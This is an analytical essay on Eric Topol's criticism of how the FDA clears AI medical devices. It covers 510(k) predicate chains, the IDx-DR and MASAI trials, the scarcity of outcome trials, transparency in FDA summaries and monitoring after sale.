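# Eric Topol on how the FDA regulates and clears AI medical devices

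## Clearance, approval and Topol's objection to the low bar

Eric Topol is an American cardiologist at Scripps Research in California, where he founded and directs the Scripps Research Translational Institute. He expects artificial intelligence (AI) to make medicine more accurate, and argued in his 2019 book *Deep Medicine* that it could also make care more humane. But he criticizes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets AI products onto the market.

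The FDA regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. AI-enabled examples include software for detecting tumors on scans or abnormal heart rhythms. In his *Daedalus* essay *The Future of AI-Facilitated Medicine*, Topol (2026) sees "significant risks and issues" in "permissive regulatory oversight" that relies mainly on "low-bar clearance instead of formal approvals". His objection depends on the legal difference between clearance and approval.

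### Risk classes and routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by the harm they could do. Meskó and Topol (2023) give examples of each in *The imperative for regulatory oversight of large language models*. Class I covers low-risk devices such as dental floss, whose makers must register their products, label them properly and follow good manufacturing practice. Class II covers moderate-risk devices such as infusion pumps and powered wheelchairs, for which the FDA adds special controls like performance standards or surveillance after sale. Class III covers devices that sustain life or could do serious harm, such as pacemakers and artificial heart valves. Most AI-enabled devices fall in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

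A moderate-risk device usually reaches the market by 510(k) clearance, named for a section of the device law. The applicant picks a device already legally on sale, called the predicate, and must show that the new one is "substantially equivalent" to it. The FDA compares the two devices' intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The new device may use different technology as long as the change raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it is as safe and effective as the predicate. *FDA Oversight*, a brief for the Bipartisan Policy Center (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), calls this the fastest and least burdensome route and notes that it often requires no clinical trial.

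If a low- or moderate-risk device has no predicate, its maker can file a De Novo request. The applicant must show that general rules and special controls are enough to give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If the FDA grants the request, it creates a new device type, and later applicants can use the first product as their predicate. Premarket approval (PMA) is the route for Class III devices and the only one that, strictly speaking, ends in an "approval". The applicant must supply clinical evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, whatever else is on the market.

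Very few AI-enabled devices have taken that route. Bertalan Meskó and Topol counted 521 on the FDA's public list in April 2023, 96% of them with 510(k) clearance. Meskó, who directs the Medical Futurist Institute in Budapest, repeated the count in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) and found 1,614.

| Route | April 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 500 (96%) | 1,553 (96%) |
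| De Novo | 18 | 40 |
| Premarket approval | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 521 | 1,614 |

The total tripled, but the share cleared through 510(k) did not change. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that Pouyan Golshani and colleagues found the same share in a separate count, with 1,376 of the 1,430 devices that the FDA authorized through December 2025 coming through 510(k). All these figures depend on one list, which the FDA's own staff do not regard as complete.

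The FDA says on its *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page that it finds entries for the list mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public documents.

Topol has not always distinguished clearance from approval. He and Meskó wrote in 2023 that most devices "were approved with a 510(k) clearance", and Meskó's 2026 title calls all 1,600 "FDA-Approved". The slip is common in medical journals and the press, but it obscures the distinction Topol's later complaint relies on.

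### How one clearance leads to another

A predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a clearance can depend on a chain of comparisons going back decades. Szabo described one such chain in *Artificial Intelligence Is Rushing Into Patient Care*, written for Kaiser Health News. In 2018 the FDA cleared an AI product that helps doctors diagnose liver and lung cancer, based on its similarity to imaging software from 20 years earlier. The FDA had cleared that software because it was substantially equivalent to products on sale before 1976. Congress set up the present system of device review that year, so those older products had never gone through it.

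Szabo does not name the cancer software, but the date and the two organs fit Arterys Oncology DL, which the FDA received on November 16, 2017 and cleared 70 days later. In its clearance letter, the FDA classed the product as a "picture archiving and communications system", the category for software that stores and displays scans. Innolitics, a firm that compiles FDA records, lists two AI functions for it, outlining lung nodules and liver lesions in three dimensions. Comparison with a 1990s image viewer is a fair test of whether a new program displays scans properly, but a poor test of whether a neural network outlines a tumor correctly. To judge that, the FDA would need test results from the network itself. Innolitics has no performance figures for either function, but Arterys may have submitted some, since the FDA leaves most of an application out of its public summaries.

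The route was typical for its time. Of the 14 AI products that the FDA authorized in 2017 and 2018, 11 went through 510(k), and none of those appeared to have had new clinical testing. Szabo took these figures from a journal article by Hwang, Kesselheim and Vokinger (2019), *Lifecycle Regulation of Artificial Intelligence– and Machine Learning–Based Software Devices*.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, a Stanford preprint, Youssef, Fronk and colleagues (2024) traced the predicate chains of 98 AI radiology devices. They started with the 298 radiology devices on the FDA's list of 510(k)-cleared AI software at the end of October 2023 and excluded 200 that manage or process images, leaving those that help a radiologist find, judge or prioritize disease. For each device, they looked up the predicate in the public summary, then the predicate's predicate, and so on back to the parent device.

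Most of the lines were orderly. All 67 triage programs, which move urgent scans up the queue, trace back to a single De Novo product from Viz.ai, and all six programs that only mark suspicious spots trace back to RapidScreen RS-2000. Youssef and colleagues found no mismatch of function in either group.

The problems were among the remaining 25 programs, which help with diagnosis. Their predicates trace back to QuantX, for breast lesions, and OsteoDetect, for bone fractures. The makers of Transpara, which looks for breast cancer on mammograms, used OsteoDetect as their predicate, and Transpara then became the usual predicate for later breast products. The makers of a program that detects coronary artery disease on ultrasound claimed equivalence to one that examines breast lesions, and the makers of a program for collapsed lungs claimed equivalence to a fracture detector. Youssef and colleagues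 found that six of the eight diagnosis-only programs differed in clinical function from their claimed predicates, as did four of the 17 or 18 (they give both totals) that combine detection with diagnosis.

That is ten devices out of 98, a real but contained problem. Some of the looseness also comes from the FDA's definitions. The device type it created for QuantX covers any lesion suspicious of cancer, so a prostate program fits easily, but coronary disease is much harder to fit. Youssef and colleagues also compared the devices' purposes, not their accuracy. Transpara may read mammograms very well, but its odd comparison with a fracture detector is no reason to think so.

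### Does the objection hold?

Topol's objection to the low bar takes up one sentence in *Daedalus*, and he gives no argument for it there. The argument would be roughly that the FDA clears a device by judging how similar it is to an older one, which reveals little about how a new algorithm performs. On this reasoning, nobody should take clearance as proof that a device works.

The description of clearance is accurate, but it leaves out the performance data. The best evidence on this comes from a petition to loosen the 510(k) requirement, which the FDA defended. In October 2025 the radiology AI company Harrison.ai, through the firm Rubrum Advising, asked the agency to exempt four types of radiology software from 510(k) review under certain conditions, including that the maker already held a clearance. The FDA refused on April 1, 2026. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k)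 exemption arguments* that the agency had looked back at every 510(k) it cleared under one product code for computer-aided detection or diagnosis over several years. It had put all of them on hold at some point, in each case partly because of deficiencies in the performance testing or its results. Many of those applicants had obtained an earlier authorization for a similar product.

So reviewers do look at how the algorithm performs, and they send applicants back, though this is the FDA's own account and concerns a single product code. The data don't have to come from a prospective study, meaning one planned in advance and run on new patients. In *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, a 2026 review of 1,016 devices, Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues found that fewer than one in five cited any prospective validation.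 The FDA does require some testing, but its standard is lower than what most doctors would expect of a new drug.

The claim that similarity to an older device reveals little is stronger. Loganathan and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger in which as many as a third of the predicates for AI devices contained no AI. When the older product has no algorithm, there is no algorithmic performance to compare. The FDA similarly argued against Harrison.ai that much of the work behind an AI product for one medical use may not carry over to another, and that a past clearance does not guarantee that the maker will develop the next product well. This reasoning is consistent with Topol's, though the agency concluded that it must keep reviewing each device by 510(k), not that the 510(k) is too weak. The claim is weaker when both devices do the same job on the same kind of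 scan, as many of the triage programs do, because the FDA can then hold the new product to the accuracy of the old one.

Whether clearance proves that a device "works" depends on what the word means. If it means that the software reads a scan about as well as a comparable product, clearance is decent evidence, at least where the FDA asked for good test data. If it means that patients live longer or avoid illness, clearance is hardly evidence at all, and Topol is right. Lunde (2026) reports that of 1,357 AI medical devices cleared, only 3 were tested on patient outcomes. But the regulatory route alone does not determine how good the evidence is. The eye-screening system IDx-DR, for example, went through a prospective trial before it got its De Novo authorization.

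### The case for clearance

Defenders of the 510(k) base their argument on risk. Sandalow and colleagues describe a system in which the FDA asks for more testing as the possible harm rises, and most AI devices advise a clinician who makes the decision. A program that prioritizes scans in a queue does not obviously need the same evidence as an implanted pacemaker.

This argument depends heavily on clinicians' ability to catch mistakes, which the FDA doubts. Harrison.ai claimed in its petition that radiologists would readily notice when a change had made the software worse. The agency answered that on a screening mammogram, a doctor often cannot tell a true alarm from a false one without a biopsy. Diana Zuckerman, president of the National Center for Health Research, told Szabo that companies have had to recall even low- and moderate-risk devices because of serious dangers to patients. In 2011,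 a National Academy of Medicine committee concluded that the FDA should scrap the 510(k) process and start over.

The better defense of the low bar is the burden a higher one would place on the FDA and manufacturers. The FDA authorized more than 330 AI-enabled devices in 2025, about sixteen times the 21 that have received premarket approval since its list begins in 1995. If all of the 2025 devices had needed premarket approval, the agency would have had to review them with fewer people. Sandalow and colleagues put FDA staffing in September 2025 nearly 15% below its 2023 level. They also report that some manufacturers have dropped promising tools because of the cost and complexity of authorization, and that others word their claims so that their products escape FDA review entirely. A much higher bar would probably lead more manufacturers to avoid review, leaving patients with software the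 FDA had not examined.

Some companies find even the current bar too high. According to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*, Harrison.ai's side argued in the petition that US rules are burdensome and poorly suited to fast-changing AI, so manufacturers offer Americans only a limited version of their products. Most of the more than 45 public comments opposed the exemption. RSNA, the Radiological Society of North America, objected that it would let entirely new kinds of software into clinics without premarket review. The FDA recently declined to lower the bar, which Topol already considers low.

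It is unclear what Topol would put in place of the low bar. His *Daedalus* essay names no device or class of devices that should have needed approval. He and Meskó named none in 2023, and he does not appear to have done so anywhere else. The omission matters because the possible readings would have very different consequences. Requiring premarket approval for every AI program would overwhelm the FDA. Requiring it only for software that acts without a clinician's review would affect few of the products now on the list. The FDA could also keep the current routes and use special controls to demand better clinical data from whole types of Class II device. That would address much of the concern about weak evidence, though the products would still be cleared, not approved.

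## Accuracy, patient benefit and the trials Topol asks for

Better clinical data could come from several kinds of study, and a device can pass one and fail the next. The cheapest is a retrospective study, in which the maker runs the algorithm on stored scans and checks its answers against known diagnoses. A prospective study is harder to pass because the patients are new and ordinary clinic staff may take the pictures. But even a prospective study may measure only accuracy. To learn whether the device helps patients keep their sight or live longer, researchers have to follow them, ideally in a randomized trial that assigns them by chance to care with or without it.

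Topol was using these distinctions by 2018, when he and Pearse Keane, an ophthalmologist at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, published the commentary *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis*. It discussed IDx-DR, the first AI system the FDA authorized to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the image.

### The IDx-DR trial

IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that is the main cause of blindness in working-age Americans. Treatment works best early, yet fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined on schedule. With IDx-DR, a staff member in a primary care office photographs both retinas, and the software recommends a visit to an eye specialist or, according to BioCentury's *AI diagnostic software gets FDA approval for diabetic retinopathy*, another test in a year.

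*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 900 people with diabetes at 10 primary care sites, none of whom had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and got four hours of training. IDx, the software's maker, paid for the study, but an outside contractor locked the software before the study began and kept the company from accessing it until the data were final. Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic pictures of the same eyes, and experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results.

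The main measures were sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. The targets, discussed with the FDA beforehand, were 85.0% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. IDx-DR exceeded both, with a sensitivity of 87.2% (173 of the 198 people who had more than mild retinopathy) and a specificity of 90.7%.

An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Keane and Topol thought such a drop was to be expected when software moves from old data to new patients. But some of the drop came from a harder test, because the laboratory experts judged the same pictures as the software, while the Wisconsin graders saw more than twice as much of the retina.

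Keane and Topol also scrutinized the trial's margin of success. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could lie below the 85.0% target. The main analysis also left out 40 participants whose reference images the Wisconsin center could not grade. Abràmoff and colleagues had calculated that sensitivity would fall to 80.7% in the worst case, if the software was wrong about all 40. They stressed that this still ruled out 75%, the level the trial's formal test was designed to exclude. Keane and Topol replied that it no longer met the 85.0% target. Both claims are correct, and although the software is very unlikely to have been wrong about all 40, the calculation shows how much the result depended on a few dozen people.

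### Why accuracy was not enough

Keane and Topol still called the study a milestone. Earlier tests of AI on medical images had mostly used old data and research prototypes, whereas Abràmoff and colleagues tested a commercial product in working clinics. Keane and Topol's main reservation concerned whether patients "directly benefit from the use of such AI systems." For retinopathy, they wanted to know whether patients ended up with good eyesight, or at least eyesight no worse than without the system, which the trial did not measure.

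A correct reading saves sight only if the patient goes to the specialist and gets treatment in time. A negative result can also reassure people who have something else wrong. Keane and Topol pointed out that some patients screened with IDx-DR would have glaucoma, detached retinas or eye tumors, which it would not identify. In the trial, it did not flag 6 of the 11 people with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma.

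The gap between accuracy and proven patient benefit is smaller for autonomous eye screening than for many AI devices, because doctors already have good evidence that finding retinopathy early prevents blindness. Later randomized trials have strengthened the case for this screening, though they did not measure sight. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) found that on days when an eye clinic in Bangladesh used the AI's diagnoses, it completed 40% more visits by diabetic patients per specialist hour. The gain came from patients whom the AI cleared without a specialist, not from specialists seeing patients faster. In the ACCESS trial, described in the review *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*, autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes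 who completed their screening to 100%.

### Did later eye systems face a higher bar?

Keane and Topol predicted that later retinopathy systems would probably face a higher bar. The legal bar was instead lower, because those systems could use the 510(k) route with IDx-DR as a predicate. The FDA cleared EyeArt in 2020 and an updated version in 2023. AEYE-DS and iPredict-DR followed.

| System | Authorization | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity |
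|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 2018, De Novo | 87.2% (81.8–91.2) | 90.7% |
| AEYE-DS with handheld camera, study 1 | 2024, 510(k) | 92% (79–97) | 94% |
| AEYE-DS with handheld camera, study 2 | 2024, 510(k) | 93% (80–97) | 89% |
| iPredict-DR | 2026, 510(k) | 85.6% (80.3–89.7) | 91.8% |

These clearances had better evidence behind them than the route might suggest. When the FDA (2024) cleared AEYE-DS for a handheld camera, the predicate was the product's own earlier version, but the maker still supplied two prospective studies. The FDA (2026) cleared iPredict-DR, with IDx-DR as its predicate, after a prospective trial that enrolled 922 people and used the same Wisconsin reading center. The special controls for this device type appear to have kept clinical testing a requirement.

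But the standard doesn't seem to have risen much. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) gives the first AEYE-DS trial's goals as 82% sensitivity, which is below IDx-DR's target, and 87% specificity, which is above it. iPredict-DR's sensitivity is slightly lower than IDx-DR's was eight years earlier, though the two figures are not fully comparable because iPredict-DR's maker counted most people with ungradable reference images as having the disease, instead of leaving them all out. Neither clearance summary contains results on patients' eyesight, so the forecast was wrong on that point.

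Keane and Topol also wondered whether clinics would buy IDx-DR, since it needed a camera costing about $18,000. That doubt has held up better. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, whose company competes with IDx-DR and EyeArt, put the two systems' combined share of US retinopathy screening at less than 0.1%.

### From computer-aided mammography to MASAI

Keane and Topol used the example of computer-aided detection, older software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, to show why they wanted more than accuracy figures. The FDA authorized it in 1998. By 2008, radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older Americans. In 2015, Lehman and colleagues concluded in a large study that it did not improve accuracy and might lead radiologists to miss cancers. Insurers were paying extra for software "with no established benefit to women".

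This is a strong warning against trusting authorization and popularity, but it doesn't quite support the prospective trials of patient outcomes that Keane and Topol used it to argue for. Lehman and colleagues studied accuracy, and a good early study of radiologists working with the software could have exposed the same problem without measuring deaths.

Topol's preferred model for a trial is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Science Friday's *From Scans To Office Visits* (2024), he called it "compelling evidence" and said most other medical imaging lacked evidence of that kind. In the same broadcast, he said it was "unconscionable" to charge American women $40 for an AI reading of their mammogram.

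The MASAI researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. The software was Transpara, which had an odd predicate, a bone-fracture detector, but later acquired some of the best trial evidence in the field.

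Topol was premature in telling Science Friday that the trial had shown "marked superiority for accuracy" in 80,000 women. The review *Augmentation or erosion* reports that the interim analysis found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The complete detection results were stronger. The expert-panel paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, with 44% less reading work for radiologists.

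Finding more cancers does not always help patients, since some tumors would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are found after a clear screening and before the next one is due. If AI finds dangerous tumors earlier, there should be fewer interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

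That is a 12% reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had agreed in advance to accept up to 20% more, so they could conclude that AI-supported screening was no worse, but not that it prevented interval cancers. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) nevertheless presents the reduction as an achievement. Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI support (80.5% versus 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

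Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, told Science Media Centre Spain that the MASAI trial covered one country and one AI system and did not evaluate long-term outcomes. So it doesn't show that women live longer, and it doesn't answer the question that Keane and Topol asked about IDx-DR. The same is true of the 40 randomized colonoscopy trials that Topol cites in *Daedalus*, in which AI helped doctors find over 20% more polyps and other growths. Topol seems willing to call a large randomized trial of detection compelling, a standard that is easier to meet than proof of better health.

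### How many devices have such trials?

The broadest count is a census that Lunde and five co-authors published in *PLOS Digital Health* in August 2026. Topol was not a co-author, but their argument is close to his. They listed 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorized through December 5, 2025, and linked only 34 of them, or 2.5%, to registered prospective trials. Twelve had posted results in the trial registry, and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Three, or 0.2%, had a trial whose primary endpoint was a patient outcome.

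| Specialty | Share of devices with a registered trial | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 of 62 |
| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 of 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 of 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 of 22 |
| All other specialties | 14.8% | 13 of 88 |

Of the 34 trials, 28 had accuracy or another indirect measure as the primary endpoint, and three assessed matters such as workflow. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials. Only nine had more than 500 participants. The paper's table classifies four of the 34 as retrospective, which appears inconsistent with its headline figure.

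To match devices with trials, the team used a program to collect registration numbers from the FDA's online 510(k) summaries, then searched the medical database PubMed for publications containing those numbers. The team also searched PubMed for the names of devices and makers combined with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". This approach works well when the company ran a trial to get clearance and the FDA's summary mentions it, but badly for trials that came later or that independent researchers ran.

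The census almost certainly left MASAI out of its count, although the paper cites the trial in its introduction. MASAI took place only in Sweden, and the table of trial locations has no entry for a trial in a single country outside the United States. The Bangladeshi productivity trial, which was also registered and also tested an FDA-authorized system, is probably missing for the same reason. The census may also undercount devices with De Novo authorization or premarket approval, because they have different summary documents. A trial that recorded deaths as a secondary endpoint would not count as testing patient outcomes. Makers may also hold unpublished studies.

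The figure of three is therefore a minimum, and the paper's title, which says that only three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", is too definite. But the conclusion hardly depends on the exact number. Even if the team had missed nine out of every ten outcome trials, the true share would still be about 2%. The census did not cover trials of other medical devices, so it can't show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

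### The cost of waiting

The main objection to asking for more trials is that they are slow. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its main result appeared almost five years later. It used version 1.7 of the Transpara software, which had been updated by then. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a retrospective study, also covers version 2.1, which gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Lunde and co-authors accept that a product may be obsolete by the time its trial ends.

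Doctors continue to make mistakes in the meantime, and Topol cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable nearly 800,000 Americans a year. For people with diabetes who skip their eye exams, the alternative to imperfect software may be no exam.

Topol himself has argued much of this. In an interview with the journal EMJ (2026), he said that AI will make mistakes but that "human errors occur at a much higher rate". In the same answer, he asked for "high-quality, rigorous research before fully deploying these technologies".

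His comparison of error rates is too sweeping. The 800,000 figure covers all of American medicine, and he gives no matching figure for AI. Two years earlier, on Science Friday, he had treated AI's error rate as not yet established by large studies. The evidence is better for particular tasks. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists caught only 33%, 34% and 73% of retinopathy cases by the same grading standard, well below IDx-DR's 87.2%. But radiologists were also missing cancers in 1998, and computer-aided detection did not help them. Frequent human error means that a good device could do a lot of good, but it is not evidence that a particular device is good, and delaying a device leads to more deaths only if it works.

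Topol's two positions are compatible if he isn't asking for proof of better outcomes before any device goes on sale. His word "fully" allows limited use while research continues, and Keane and Topol granted in 2018 that randomized trials "may not be feasible or warranted in every case". Lunde and co-authors propose one way to do this, in which makers would test software on varied old data before clearance, run prospective studies with at least 500 people around the time of clearance, and complete outcome trials with at least 2,000 people afterward. Topol does not appear to have endorsed that plan or offered his own.

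He and Keane also left open which devices could do without a randomized trial. Retinopathy screening is a reasonable candidate because doctors already know that early treatment saves sight, but cancer screening is a poor one because some of the extra tumors that AI finds may be harmless. Yet a retinopathy system prompted Keane and Topol to ask for outcome trials.

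## What should be disclosed and what should be monitored after sale

Doctors can judge the evidence for a device only if somebody publishes it, and a device that performs well when it is authorized may perform worse a few years later. In *Daedalus*, Topol writes that trust in medical AI "stems from transparency and compelling medical research to identify benefits and harms". He doesn't define transparency, a word people use for at least three different things.

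### Three meanings of transparency

Disclosure can mean publishing the validation evidence, including how the maker tested the device, on how many patients, and with what results. It can also mean describing the training and test data, including which hospitals supplied the images and the age, sex and ethnicity of the patients, so that a clinic can see whether its own patients resemble them. A third meaning is explainability, or showing how a model reaches a particular output. For example, a saliency map highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the result. A company can publish an excellent trial of a model that nobody understands, or add saliency maps to a program it has barely tested.

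Topol most consistently asks for the evidence. In Woebot Health's *AI & Healthcare*, an undated interview apparently from 2023, he wanted randomized trials or rigorous prospective work to win over clinicians. But he did not insist on explainability. He argued that doctors use anesthesia and electroconvulsive therapy without knowing how they work, and asked why we should "hold machines to a different standard if the validation is really solid." He expected researchers to get better at explaining models and hoped medicine would eventually have both solid validation and explainability.

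The comparison with anesthesia is imperfect because an anesthetist sees within minutes whether the patient is asleep, while a radiologist may not learn for a year or more that the software missed a tumor. An explanation could help in the meantime, for instance by showing that the model had reacted to a marker on the film instead of the lung. But a saliency map can highlight the right spot on a scan even when the model's output is wrong, so explanations are a poor substitute for testing. Topol's priorities seem right, and they make publication more important because doctors must rely mostly on test results if nobody can follow how a model produces its output.

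Meskó and Topol asked for more in their 2023 paper. They wrote that clinicians and patients should get "explanations for the AI's recommendations", and they wanted regulation to ensure transparency about how the AI makes decisions. The paper was about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, but that does not explain the difference, because Topol told Woebot Health that his reasoning also applied to those models. He may have had two kinds of explanation in mind, though neither the paper nor the interview distinguishes between them. A chatbot can cite a treatment guideline to support its advice even if nobody understands the calculations that produced the advice.

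Meskó and Topol wanted regulators to require diverse and representative data sources, and they noted that details of how OpenAI trained GPT-4 had not been made public. Outsiders could hardly check whether a model's data was diverse unless its maker also had to describe that data, which is a separate requirement.

### What the FDA's public summaries contain

For most devices, the main public source on testing is the summary that the FDA posts after authorization. In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2025, researchers reviewed 1,012 summaries for AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorized through December 2024. They scored each summary on 17 characteristics of the model's development and performance. The average score was 3.3 out of 17. Nearly half of the summaries included no clinical study, and more than half included no performance figure.

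In 2021 the FDA issued principles of good machine learning practice, written with its Canadian and British counterparts, but average scores rose afterward by only 0.88 points (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23). Descriptions of patients are especially rare. A separate study of 691 devices found that only 31 summaries gave the demographics of the people in the tests. Disclosure has been poor in Europe too. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* cites a finding by van Leeuwen and colleagues that only 36 of 100 AI products on the European market had peer-reviewed performance data.

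Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston, who have helped develop FDA-cleared AI devices, distinguish rigor, the quality of the testing, from transparency, how much of it outsiders can see. They think that concluding makers barely test these products confuses the two. The abstract of an earlier preprint, *Rigor and transparency in FDA authorization of AI-enabled medical devices*, warns that conclusions about rigor "may sometimes instead reflect limited transparency".

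Their main example is software that measures things on scans, such as the size of an organ. FDA guidance implies that makers could test some of these products only on synthetic "phantom" data, with no patients involved. Carey reports in *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards* that Diab and Lotter suspect nearly all makers of such software have used clinical data anyway, even where the summary does not mention it. In their experience, the FDA expects test data from several clinical sites whose data was not used to train the model, with patients who resemble the intended population. Lotter added that summaries become less informative when a maker modifies a device and files another 510(k).

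The claim rests on weak evidence, the phrases "suspect" and "in our experience", and outsiders can't check it because the files are closed. But it fits the FDA's account of putting computer-aided detection products on hold over their performance testing. Some makers may also have done prospective validation without citing it, so the finding that fewer than one in five devices cited it may understate how many had it.

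The distinction weakens any inference by Topol that a device with a thin summary was thinly tested. He and Meskó come close to inferring this when they write that few authorized devices went through randomized trials and that there was little or no transparency. They cite only a 2020 review of published studies comparing AI with clinicians, which did not examine the FDA's files. Topol's call for openness still holds, and is arguably stronger, because good tests do little for trust if nobody can read them. His complaint about patient benefit also holds, since a maker with a successful outcome trial would want to advertise it.

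Diab and Lotter also think current testing is sometimes inadequate. They want the FDA to rule out phantom-only testing for AI measurement software and to require studies with human readers for AI that cleans up or reconstructs images. They would also require prospective studies for software that reads radiology images on its own, but still allow retrospective ones for software that assists a radiologist. For transparency, they propose a mandatory reporting checklist for 510(k) summaries and a performance database run by a third party. The checklist seems the easiest remedy for the problem Topol describes, since makers would only have to report tests they had already done.

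### Why a device can get worse after sale

Even a full account of testing describes a device only as it performed at the time. A locked algorithm gives the same output for the same input, but the inputs change. A hospital may start treating older or sicker patients than those in the training data, or buy a scanner that produces sharper images. An update to the hospital's record system may alter how it stores a lab value that the algorithm uses. The maker may also update the algorithm, fixing one weakness but creating another. Any of these changes could cause the software to miss a few more cases each month without visibly breaking down.

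Adaptive algorithms keep changing in use, so the version used on patients is no longer the version the FDA reviewed. They may improve, but they can also learn from bad data. If doctors accept an algorithm's wrong reading and it goes into the record as the diagnosis, the algorithm may later learn from its own mistake as if it were correct.

Topol has mostly stressed the advantages of letting algorithms keep learning after approval. FDA staff Shick, Webber and colleagues (2024) also list the ability to learn and adapt among the technology's strengths in *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*. In an interview with Woebot Health, Topol complained that algorithms "were frozen the day they get approved" and that this had diminished their power. He linked the freezing to a failure to exploit AI's "autodidactic function". In their paper, he and Meskó treated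 these as separate issues and concluded that the FDA had solved neither. A model can teach itself from unlabeled data during development and still be locked when it goes on sale.

If the FDA let algorithms keep learning, as Topol wants, evidence gathered before sale would go out of date faster, and patients would depend more on the monitoring he also requests.

### The FDA's tools after sale

The FDA's oldest tool is the adverse event report, which manufacturers and hospitals file when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in certain ways. The study of 691 devices cleared by July 2023 found 489 reports about 36 of them: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Makers had recalled 40 of the devices a total of 113 times, including 27 recalls of one product.

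These figures are weak evidence about algorithms. Many of the products are whole machines, and the reasons for recalls included a cracked probe handle and lubricating grease that left marks on head scans. About three-quarters of the recalls involved software, but often the fault was an ordinary one, such as sending images to the wrong patient's record. Errors are also reported only if someone notices them and connects them to the device, which is difficult when the error is a missed tumor. The 655 devices without any reports may be safe, or nobody may have noticed their failures.

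Section 522 of the device law also lets the FDA order a maker to collect data on a device already on sale. Coleman and Pencina (2025), in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, note that the FDA regards this authority as limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

In 2017, the FDA launched a more ambitious pilot, Pre-Cert, with nine companies. The agency would assess a company's general quality and safety practices, then give its software a lighter review in exchange for data on performance in use. The FDA ended the pilot in September 2022 and concluded that a full program would need new legislation. Meskó and Topol wrote in July 2023 that AI products "may also be subject to" Pre-Cert, although the pilot had already ended.

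Makers of AI devices can now use predetermined change control plans, on which the FDA issued final guidance in December 2024. In its application, a maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain its model on images from a new scanner and release the update once it passed the agreed tests.

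This addresses part of Topol's complaint about frozen algorithms, but it allows only changes the maker foresaw. Coleman and Pencina mention criticism that the guidance doesn't fully cover algorithms that learn continuously. The plans deal mainly with deliberate changes to the software, so they offer little protection when only the patients change.

The FDA's work on monitoring AI devices after sale is mostly preliminary. According to *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, its draft guidance of January 2025 put more emphasis on tracking performance after sale, but called transparency and explainability "important factors" without requiring them. The agency has since asked for public comment on how to measure real-world performance and detect decline. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, published in The Regulatory Review in August 2026, still described that effort as preliminary.

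### What monitoring Topol has asked for

Meskó and Topol wrote in 2023 that oversight of language models should include "continuous monitoring and evaluation mechanisms", because the models adapt their answers to the user and the context. They compared this with what adaptive medical devices would need. They also called the performance of AI tools over time and across populations a critical challenge for regulators. But the paper's five closing recommendations do not include monitoring.

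Topol wrote in *Daedalus* that there are no objective data on the benefits and harms of AI that patients use without a clinician, and that this "needs to be captured and monitored on an ongoing basis".

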